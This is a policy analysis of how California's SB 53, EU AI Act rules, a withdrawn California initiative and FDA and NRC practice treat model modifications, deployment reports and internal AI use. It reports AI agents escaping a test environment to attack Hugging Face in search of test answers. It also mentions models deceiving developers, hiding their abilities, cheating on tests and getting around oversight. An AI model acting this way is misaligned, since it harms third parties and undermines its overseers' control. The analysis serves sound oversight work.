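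Autonomy is how much a system can do without a person checking its work. An agent that can spend a company's money poses different risks from a chatbot built on the same weights. The time a system runs unchecked is convenient to measure, but a 24-hour threshold would cover a program that sorts photographs over a weekend and miss one that breaks into a network in an hour. Customers also decide much of a system's autonomy when they build a model into their own software.

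California's law uses none of these measures, though a good rule probably needs several, because any one alone would leave large gaps.

### California's undefined phrase

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model but doesn't define that phrase, although the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, defines twelve other terms. Another provision counts later training toward the compute threshold, but it determines only whether a model is a frontier model, not whether a change is substantial.

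The statute does not direct any agency to settle the question either. Earlier drafts let the attorney general make rules about the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but legislators removed that power. The Department of Technology must review certain definitions every year, but they all concern which models and companies the law covers. The Office of Emergency Services can recognize federal rules only for incident reports.

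Large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide which changes to report, and SB 53 requires them to comply with those frameworks. A company that promised to report any model that scored above a certain level on a hacking test would have to do so. But a promise to report only "significant" improvements would commit a company to very little, and two companies could treat the same change differently without either breaking the law. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they don't have to explain to anyone how they decide.

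Another California law, AB 2013, does define a similar term. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data when they release a system or a "substantial modification" to one, according to the digest that opens the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The term covers any update that materially changes how a system functions or performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning. SB 53 does not adopt this definition. If a court applied it to SB 53, many routine updates would probably need a new transparency report, since developers usually retrain a model to improve its performance.

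A stranger's release of a modified model should not trigger the original developer's duty to report under SB 53, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version. This is unclear at first sight, however. *More on SB 53*, a critique published on Substack before the bill passed, asked "But modified by whom?" and warned that the original developer might have to report changes made by strangers, whom it might be unable to identify if it had released the weights. The final text does not have a sentence ruling this out, as the critique had proposed.

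According to the same critique, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has no duties under the bill. One reader objected that the compute used in the original training counts too. Under the final law, the fine-tuned model is a frontier model because its compute total includes the original training run, but the company that fine-tuned it is usually not a frontier developer. A frontier model can therefore reach the public without anyone having to report on it.

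### The European Union's rules for outside firms

The EU treats the original developer and outside firms differently. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), further training by the original developer does not create a new model. It counts as the same model from the start of its first large training run until the end of its use, so the developer has to keep assessing risks and updating its documentation throughout. These duties apply even if a change is small or the developer renames the model.

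An outside firm takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative threshold, the guidelines treat the firm as the provider of the modified model if the change uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

Outside firms often do not know that figure. If a firm cannot find out or estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (a third of 10^25) for a model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

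The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. A fixed number would have been stricter for people who modify large models than for those who make similar changes to small ones.

A firm that exceeds the threshold has to document only its modification and the data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission and meet the AI Act's extra safety requirements for the modified model.

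The one-third test is very lenient for large models. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet it and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The test also has little connection with research suggesting that a firm could make a model much more dangerous with a small fraction of the threshold compute. Under the guidelines, however, the test is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the change was significant. The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A firm that removed a model's safety training with very little compute therefore could not be certain that it had no duties.

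### When a Model Report needs updating

Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must also keep their Model Reports up to date. Each report explains why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation.

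The code gives examples of what can make an update necessary. Further post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer may have changed the model's capabilities. Customers may be using the model in new ways. A serious incident or near miss may have involved the model or a similar one, or researchers may have shown that the original tests were unreliable. A developer may therefore have to provide an update even if it has not changed the model.

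In another example, the developer has to list in its original report the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold, and it must update the report if one of them comes about. Suppose a developer argued that a model was safe because it could not complete a certain kind of cyberattack without expert help. If a later version could, the developer would find it hard to claim that the change was minor.

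Before a developer puts a deliberately changed model on the market, it must finish a full risk assessment and update its report. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem to do both. It must then give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it. The report is confirmed once the company completes its internal approvals, so the five days may begin well after staff discover the problem. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version with the main reasons for proceeding.

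Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. This covers small changes that add up, because a developer cannot avoid the update by keeping each change below some threshold. The requirement does not apply if the model's capabilities, behavior and access to tools have not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. Each update must include a log of what changed and why.

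Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at points they set in advance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access, among other measures. If the results are worrying, the developer must look more closely. Under the code, developers therefore use simple measures to schedule tests and report based on the risk those tests reveal. This is better than using compute thresholds as the only trigger, but it depends on developers choosing sensible points and testing honestly.

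### California's ballot initiative 25-0034

The most detailed set of numerical triggers comes from a California ballot initiative that never reached the voters. Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no background in political campaigns, proposed a state commission that would review every "capability expansion" by a leading AI company. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, left the permanent definition to the commission but supplied interim criteria. Any one of the following would have counted:

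- training or deploying a system with more than 10^26 operations, or with 50 percent more than the company's previous best system, whichever is lower;
- improving by 20 percent or more on any of four named benchmarks or their successors;
- reaching more than five million new California users within six months;
- entering certain fields for the first time, including medical diagnosis, legal or financial advice, critical infrastructure, weapons and law enforcement;
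- letting a system run for more than 24 hours without a human checking in;
- letting a system modify, copy or improve itself;
- removing or materially weakening a safety measure, content filter or form of human oversight.

A company that the commission had certified as following the best safety practices would have had to give 14 days' notice of an expansion. Other companies would have had to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could have delayed their expansions for up to 180 days if their protections were inadequate and a certified competitor had shown how to do better. Releasing a model's weights under an open license would also have counted as an expansion.

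Together the criteria cover all the kinds of change that the simpler tests miss, but several of the thresholds would have worked badly. Because of the words "whichever is lower", the 50 percent figure would have mattered only to companies whose best system had used less than about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. A company already above 10^26 would have met the criterion with every new system of that size, even one no better than its last. The benchmark criterion, by contrast, would hardly ever have applied to the companies that mattered most until the commission named harder tests. Leading models already scored too close to the maximum to improve by 20 percent on the four named tests, MMLU, HumanEval, MATH and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, programming and mathematics.

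Oldham anticipated some of these problems. The commission would have had to review the criteria every year, consider the combined effect of small changes and set up lighter procedures for less risky changes. A company could also have skipped the notice if it reasonably concluded, and recorded in writing, that a change did not materially increase the risk. The commission could have audited those decisions and penalized any made in bad faith. This exception would have removed many trivial notices, but reporting would again have depended on the company's judgment, even though the system was designed around numerical criteria.

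The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and that fees and penalties on the companies would cover most of it. The estimate covered the whole system, including the commission's work on job losses and human control.

Oldham needed 546,651 signatures to put the initiative on the ballot, according to the California Secretary of State, but he withdrew it before it could qualify. *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (Hackeling, 2026) notified county election officials on February 26. He blamed "threats and intimidation", mainly from OpenAI, which had asked a state watchdog to investigate his connections to the industry, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). He also said that he had written his proposals with help from chatbots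 and had never meant to run a serious campaign. The initiative's numbers are therefore best read as one person's first draft, but they still make it possible to work out what a precise rule would catch.

### Three changes under each set of rules

Suppose that a large developer that has signed the EU code has already released the model from the earlier compute example, which used 7.2 × 10^25 operations in its first training run. In the first case, the developer does a reinforcement learning run of 3.5 × 10^25 operations. In the second, it instead removes a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. In the third, an outside firm uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune the model after the reinforcement learning run.

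| Change | California SB 53 | EU guidelines and code | Initiative 25-0034 (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning by the developer | Transparency report by deployment | Updated Model Report before release, if capabilities change materially | 14 or 45 days' notice |
| Removal of a safety filter | Probably no transparency report; possibly a revised framework within 30 days | Updated Model Report, probably before the change | 14 or 45 days' notice |
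| Fine-tuning by an outside firm | No report | Probably no report from the firm; possibly an update by the original developer | Probably no notice |

The reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.07 × 10^26 operations, so the model becomes a frontier model under SB 53. The developer needs a transparency report because it is deploying a new frontier model, whether or not the modification was substantial. If the first run had already passed 10^26, the need for a report would depend on the test for substantial modification in the developer's own framework.

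In the EU, the model was already well above the threshold for systemic risk. The new run adds 49 percent to its compute, but the one-third test does not apply to a developer's work on its own model. The EU test for such work is whether the training materially changes the model's capabilities, which a run of this size very likely would. The increase falls just short of the initiative's 50 percent threshold, but the company would still have had to give notice because a lower threshold applies when the total exceeds 10^26.

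Removing the filter uses no training compute and leaves the weights unchanged. Since SB 53 regulates models and the filter is separate software, a developer could reasonably decide that it had not modified the model. It may still have a duty under its own framework. If it promised there to filter questions about biological weapons, it must keep the filter or change the framework, and it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", the public may never learn that the filter was removed.

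The EU code handles this case better. A developer's explanation of why the risks are acceptable would almost certainly rely on such a filter, so removing it would undermine the explanation. It is less clear whether the developer would have to update the report before removing the filter, because the duty to update in advance applies to deliberate changes "to a model", and a developer might argue that a filter is not part of one. The initiative would have avoided this doubt because it named content filters specifically.

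The outside firm's fine-tuning is the most worrying case, because all three sets of rules probably miss it. It uses 10^24 operations, less than 1 percent of the model's compute, but by the usual rule of thumb that is enough to train this model on about 280 billion tokens, which could include a very large collection of scientific papers. To reach one-third of the model's compute, the firm would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or roughly 10 trillion tokens, half as much text as the developer used in the original run. Even the fallback figure of 3.3 × 10^24 is more than three times what the firm used.

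SB 53 does not cover the firm because it has not used enough compute of its own. The initiative would have covered the firm only if it met separate tests of size, research in California and control over a frontier system, which most start-ups would not. The original developer might have to update its Model Report if it learned that the fine-tuning had changed how people used the model or had led to a serious incident, but by then the modified version would already be in use.

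Extending reporting duties to everyone who modifies a model would not work well either. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. They recommend starting with the original developers, who can restrict what customers do to a model and build safeguards that are harder to remove. They would add duties for outside firms only where those firms could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems right for models that customers fine-tune through the developer's service, since the developer can see the training data and test the result, but the approach offers much less protection once the weights are public.

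### How medical devices and nuclear plants handle changes

Other regulators have faced the same problem for decades, and two American systems are useful examples. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get approval for future changes in advance. Congress explicitly authorized this in 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, partly because software that learns from data needs frequent updates.

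A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and why the device will remain safe and effective. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company that sells software for detecting strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain the software on images from new types of scanner, and to release the retrained version only if it still detects a stated share of the strokes in a fixed set of test cases. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

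The EU code already contains much of what such a plan would need. A Model Report must outline how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months and the conditions that would invalidate its safety case. A developer could combine the two by listing the updates it expects and the test results that would require a new report. Routine updates within those limits would then need only a log entry. California could ask large developers to include the same in their frameworks, which would let outsiders check whether a model had been "substantially modified".

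The FDA's approval would be harder to transfer. The FDA can refuse to authorize a plan, but California's agencies cannot block a model's release, and a company may write a plan that is too generous to itself if no one has to approve it. Medical devices also have a defined purpose, so the FDA can ask whether stroke-detection software still detects strokes as well as before. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and further training may give it abilities the plan does not list.

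The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies more on the operator's judgment. Its rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets a nuclear plant make some changes to its equipment and procedures without prior approval. The operator first compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the accidents that could happen and how the plant would withstand them. It must apply for a license amendment if the change would alter the plant's technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. These include more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident, and the possibility of a type of accident that the report did not consider. Otherwise, the operator can go ahead. It keeps a written evaluation and sends the commission a summary of such changes at least every two years. Government inspectors check a sample of the evaluations.

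The most useful part of this system for AI is the written record of changes that the operator decided not to submit for approval. Under SB 53, a developer that concludes a modification is not substantial does not have to record why. If it had to, an investigator could later see whether the company had considered the risk, and the company would find it harder to invent a reason after an accident. The system's criteria would also work quite well for AI. A developer could ask whether a change makes a known kind of harm more likely, weakens a safeguard that its risk assessment relied on, or makes possible a kind of harm that the assessment did not cover. Those questions would catch the removal of the filter, which a compute test would miss.

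However, the nuclear rule depends on a detailed safety analysis that the regulator has already reviewed. Engineers can often estimate how a new pump affects the chance of an accident, but no one can yet say with similar confidence how a month of reinforcement learning affects the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. When estimates are this uncertain, "more than a minimal increase" is open to very different interpretations, and a developer under commercial pressure would tend to choose one that favors it. A two-year reporting interval would also be far too long for models that change every few weeks. Three months would be more suitable, and developers could add a list of unreported changes to the summaries they already send California at that interval.

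Neither system solves the problem of changes made by outsiders. Under FDA rules, a company that significantly changes the performance or safety of another manufacturer's medical device takes on a manufacturer's duties. This resembles the EU's underlying test without the one-third figure. The rule works when the modifier is a business selling a physical product, but it would be much harder to enforce against an anonymous person who downloads a model's weights, removes the safeguards and posts the result online. Developers therefore need to consider such changes in advance, when they report on the decision to release weights.

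## Reporting the decision to deploy a model, including inside the company

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it, adds safeguards and decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. California's public transparency report contains mostly the results of this process, while the EU's Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, also includes the reasoning behind the decision. Neither report gives regulators much information about models that a company keeps for its own use.

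### What the two reports contain

The table compares what SB 53 requires a large developer to include with what the EU code requires a signatory to include. It uses AGORA's copy of the statute and the text of the code in *AI Act Documents*.

| Subject | SB 53 transparency report | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its uses | Release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, restrictions | Architecture, capabilities, training method and data, past and expected uses, intended behavior |
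| Risk assessment | Summary of assessments and results | All relevant test results, methods, risk estimates and sample outputs |
| Safeguards | Other steps taken under the developer's framework | Every safeguard, why it is adequate, and its limitations |
| Outside evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Their available reports, their access, and why the developer chose them or used none |
| Who decided | Not required | How the company decided, and whether outsiders had a say |
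| Why the risk is acceptable | Not required | Detailed justification, safety margins, and conditions that would undermine it |
| Reader | The public | The AI Office |

A developer in California can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. The law encourages developers to go beyond the minimum but does not require it.

In the EU report, the developer describes the model's intended behavior, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and the subjects on which it should refuse to help. The report also contains the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. With this information, a regulator can tell whether the model malfunctioned or behaved as the developer intended. For example, if a model helps a stranger find a flaw in a bank's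 software, the regulator can check whether the developer wanted it to refuse.

SB 53 requires developers to summarize the risk assessments their own frameworks call for, so a company that promised few tests has few results to summarize. Signatories of the EU code must explain how they ran and scored each relevant test and, where possible, how the model compared with people. They must also supply at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more. An expert reading these might notice that a model failed a hacking task only because the test software crashed. But five examples will usually miss rare behavior. If a model cheats in 5 percent of runs, there is a 77 percent chance that none of the five will show it.

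The Californian and EU reports differ most in how they treat the decision to deploy. The EU report must explain how the company applied its decision process to a particular release. California's transparency report does not have to, although the company's framework describes the process in general terms. The EU code allows the head of research or product to be responsible for a model's risks while a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how well that person manages them. The AI Office would learn more if the report recorded any disagreement between the two, which the code does not expressly require.

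A signatory must also explain its safety margin, the allowance it makes for being wrong. Suppose a company decides that a model would be too dangerous if it could complete 50 percent of the steps in a cyberattack, and the model's best test result is 30 percent. The 20-point gap has to allow for testers who did not get the most out of the model, later improvements, and attackers who get around the safeguards. A regulator can ask why 20 points is enough, while a reader in California might learn only that the model scored below the company's limit.

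Signatories promise not to develop, sell or use a model unless its risks are acceptable, but they write their own criteria for what is acceptable. The AI Office receives the developer's argument that the risks are acceptable and can question it, but the developer can start selling the model without waiting for the Office's approval. Outsiders may see very little of that argument, because signatories have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

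### Results before and after safeguards

Testers can evaluate a model without its filters and safety training to find out what it can do, or with them to find out what an ordinary user can get it to do. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report both sets of results.

Suppose two companies each test a model on 200 dangerous requests. With safeguards on, both models help with 6 of them, or 3 percent. With safeguards off, the first model helps with 150 and the second with only 10, because it isn't capable of the rest. A report that gave only the 3 percent figure would make the models look equally safe, even though someone who stole the first model or fine-tuned away its refusals would have a far more dangerous tool than someone who did the same with the second.

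The 3 percent figure may also understate the risk from ordinary users, who can rephrase a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 3 percent chance of success, a person who tried 20 times would have about a 46 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but Bowen and colleagues similarly describe results with safeguards as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do.

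Results without safeguards are not enough either, because they don't show whether the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues set out four possible combinations of results:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Probably release it, even with open weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Possibly release it, but improve safeguards before the next model |
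| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Offer access through its own service, protect the weights and restrict fine-tuning |
| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Strengthen safeguards before any release |

They tried this approach on four models that are now old: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the released models to answer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's two models scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, at 70 to 75 percent, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, while o1 complied with only 10 to 15 percent. If a score above 60 percent counted as dangerous, o1 would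 have been suitable for release through a controlled service, but GPT-4o would not.

These results illustrate the method better than they measure the models. With 39 questions, the difference between 10 and 15 percent is about two answers, and knowing chemistry is not the same as being able to make a weapon. The results also depend heavily on the chosen limit, since all four models would have been acceptable with a limit of 80 percent instead of 60.

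One objection is that a single good argument for safety should be enough, since it may not matter whether a model refuses if it cannot do anything dangerous. Bowen and colleagues reply that the next model may be more capable and will probably rely on similar safeguards, so a company should find out early whether they work. They acknowledge that a company may have to build a version without safeguards specifically for testing, and that this version is itself worth stealing. Their proposal deals mainly with misuse by people, and would reveal less about a model that hid its abilities from its testers.

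They recommend that companies give governments the full results in confidence and tell the public at least whether a model crossed each danger threshold. The EU code comes close to this by requiring a Model Report to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. SB 53 does not require this comparison, so a Californian transparency report can give either set of results alone, as long as it accurately summarizes the assessments the developer's framework calls for.

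### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI classifies and limits risk. OpenAI believed the model might be good enough at coding to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks, especially if someone automated them.

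The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

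OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. In the model's system card, it said they were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the statement in the card clarified what it had always meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

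The card is a useful example of a Californian deployment report because the whole dispute was about one step in its reasoning. It gave OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy and said that this rested on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group. It gave no direct measurement of autonomy because OpenAI said it had no definitive way to make one. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, and pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish the evidence that might have settled the question, such as how well the proxies predict real autonomy or how close the model came to the limit.

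A Model Report would have to include more. OpenAI has signed the EU code's safety chapter, so for a covered model it offers in Europe, it must state its safety margin and the conditions that would undermine its argument, which might include a later test in which the model worked unaided for much longer than expected. But the report would go to the AI Office rather than the Midas Project.

OpenAI's legal position is weaker than its reply suggests. SB 53 excuses a false statement made in good faith if it was reasonable under the circumstances, but the exception does not mention the separate duty to comply with the framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might not be a defense. If the card narrowed the framework, the 30-day deadline for publishing a revised version may also have applied. But a court might accept that a company knows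 best what it meant by its own document, particularly if earlier drafts or internal messages supported the company's reading.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI centered on a different event, which happened during internal testing.

### Reports on models used inside the company

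A model may be more dangerous inside a company than after its release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often give staff "helpful-only" versions, which try to comply with any request. These versions may also be able to read the company's private code, run programs on its servers and start training runs. An employee may be able to change a model's instructions directly, and one AI system may direct several others with little human supervision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's internal code.

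SB 53 covers the reporting of deployment decisions mainly through confidential quarterly summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made the underlying risk assessments public. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments in 2025 replaced that public disclosure with confidential summaries.

The law requires a developer to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not directly require it to carry one out, so a company that made no assessment in a given quarter may have nothing to send. The developer's binding framework partly fills this gap, because it must describe how the company assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But a company that promised an assessment only when it saw signs of danger could go a long time without one.

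The agency may not be able to tell a company that found no serious risk from one that did not look for any. The legislature could fix this fairly easily by requiring developers to report every quarter and, if they made no assessment, to explain why. The federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have required similar reports from companies with nothing to add.

Kwon and Casper identify three wider gaps in the American and European rules, one of which they call scope ambiguity. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frameworks to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. It presumably covers a system that writes most of a company's code, but may not cover one that 20 researchers use every day. The EU's AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but it also treats a company's "own use" of a system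 as a way of putting it into service. A laboratory's use of a model for AI research fits both descriptions.

Another gap is that the rules are built around a fairly stable product, but internal systems can change every day. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March, these small changes have added up to a substantially different system. The company can also adapt several copies of the system to different jobs. Its next quarterly summary does not have to include test data. The EU code partly addresses this gap by requiring updated reports every six months, but only for models on the market.

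The third gap is that regulators can find out little for themselves about a model that stays inside the company. After a public release, customers complain, researchers run tests and journalists ask questions, none of which happens with an internal model. A regulator may need to know how much compute went into a model to establish that the law covers it, but may have no power to demand that figure until it has done so. New York's registration requirement identifies the developers but not their internal systems. Incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal that something has gone wrong, but they provide little information about normal use.

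Kwon and Casper note that developers in Europe must submit a detailed Model Report only when they put a model on the market. If a model is never marketed, the AI Office mainly sees the developer's general framework. The report on a released model narrows this gap slightly, because it must also describe how the company uses that model to develop or evaluate other models, and its six-month outlook must cover how more advanced models may differ. The office might therefore learn that a stronger system was coming, but not how it had performed in tests.

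The lack of independent information is probably the most serious of the three problems. Even if legislators defined "extensive" use or required more frequent reports, a regulator would still depend on the developer's own account. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data. They recognize that AI companies have legitimate trade secrets, but argue that other high-risk industries let regulators verify information without making it public.

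### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of experimental models, the models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They gained access to five customer datasets.

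OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. California's incident rules did not require a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt.

Under the statute, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. KQED also says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". A test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer, so a regulator could argue that some escapes of this kind are reportable. The developer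 could reasonably argue otherwise, especially if the model had exploited a technical weakness without deceiving anyone.

It is also unclear whether the quarterly summaries would cover such an event. They concern catastrophic risk from "internal use", a term SB 53 does not define, so a company might say it was testing the models rather than using them. Even if testing counted, the company would have to summarize only the assessments it had made.

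On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that by the company's own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI says it has since built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring.

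Xinhua reports another allegation, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state learned the larger number through an investigation in which it subpoenaed the company. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but an agency that received only public statements could not have checked.

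The caption of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law, along with court orders to stop the alleged practices. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for breaking its own, narrower rules.

In August OpenAI proposed that California expand SB 53. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune (2026) that the new requirements could force competitors to spend much more on safety staff and on monitoring throughout development. He argued that this could protect established companies from smaller rivals. The concern is reasonable, but a duty to report escapes during testing would put little burden on start-ups if it applied only to large developers, as most of SB 53 does.

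### Federal access before release

The federal government has tried to examine models directly instead of relying on reports. The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

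With this access, officials can run their own tests and catch problems that the developer missed or played down. Thirty days is reasonable, since the EU code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model, or about four weeks. But "up to 30 days" could mean much less, and the results would also depend on whether officials received a version without safeguards.

Little is known about how the program works. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. Companies may also have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, but without the published criteria a developer would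 normally expect from a licensing agency.

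## Keeping filings confidential, and the legal limits on demanding them

Details that help a regulator judge a model can also help others copy or attack it. Lawmakers can therefore require a developer to publish a detail, file it confidentially with an agency, or keep a record of it for officials to inspect.

Publishing filings allows the most scrutiny, because researchers, journalists and customers can compare a company's account with how its model behaves. But it also gives companies a reason to reveal as little as the law permits. They can be more candid in a confidential filing, although a company that fears prosecution may still choose its words carefully. Filing also puts another copy of the information at the agency, where thieves could try to steal it.

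If the company keeps the record itself, the regulator has no copy that could be stolen. The EU's model documentation form works this way. New York's legislature originally chose something similar for safety protocols, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). Developers would have published a redacted version and given officials the full text on request. But inspection depends on officials knowing what to ask for, and a company that expects few requests has less reason to keep good records.

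### Which audience should get which information

No single option suits everything in a report. The table gives a reasonable division for five common items.

| Item | Where it best belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Published as a rounded total | Outsiders can check whether the law applies, and competitors learn little about methods |
| Data sources | Broad categories published, full list kept for inspection | Customers and copyright holders need the categories, but the full list would help competitors build a similar model |
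| Test results | Main results published, full results filed | Outsiders can try to reproduce the main results, but sample outputs may contain dangerous information |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Filed in confidence, at least until fixed | Attackers could use them immediately, and the agency may need to warn other developers |
| Security measures | Outline published, details kept for inspection | The details mainly help thieves, and an inspector can check whether the measures work |

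Plans for a training run reveal much more about a company's strategy than a finished run does, so they belong in a confidential filing even if the company later publishes the total. A developer can also disclose that a weakness exists without explaining how to exploit it. For example, it could announce that testers got past its biological weapons filter in six hours, but give the prompts they used only to the agency.

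### What companies can withhold in California and New York

Under SB 53, developers can redact their public documents on the grounds described earlier, or to comply with another law, but only where "necessary". No agency reviews redactions in advance, so developers decide for themselves what is necessary. They must describe what they removed and why, unless the explanation would cause the harm they are trying to prevent. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. The Office of Emergency Services has no express power to demand the original, so the retention rule will matter mainly if the attorney general investigates.

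A company can avoid even these limits by leaving information out instead of redacting it. The law requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a summary can omit a worrying result without any visible redaction. The developer then has no duty under this rule to explain the omission or keep the result, though it could still break the law if the omission made the summary materially misleading. Requiring developers to keep the full assessment behind every summary would fix this with little extra work.

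SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from the public records law, which lets anyone ask to see government papers. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. This sharing provision does not mention internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether the office could show one to federal scientists better able to interpret it.

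New York's amended RAISE Act has the same grounds for redaction and the same five-year rule, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will submit their internal-use summaries through a confidential channel. Unlike California's office, New York's will have broad power to write rules, and it might use that power to specify how fully a company must explain a redaction.

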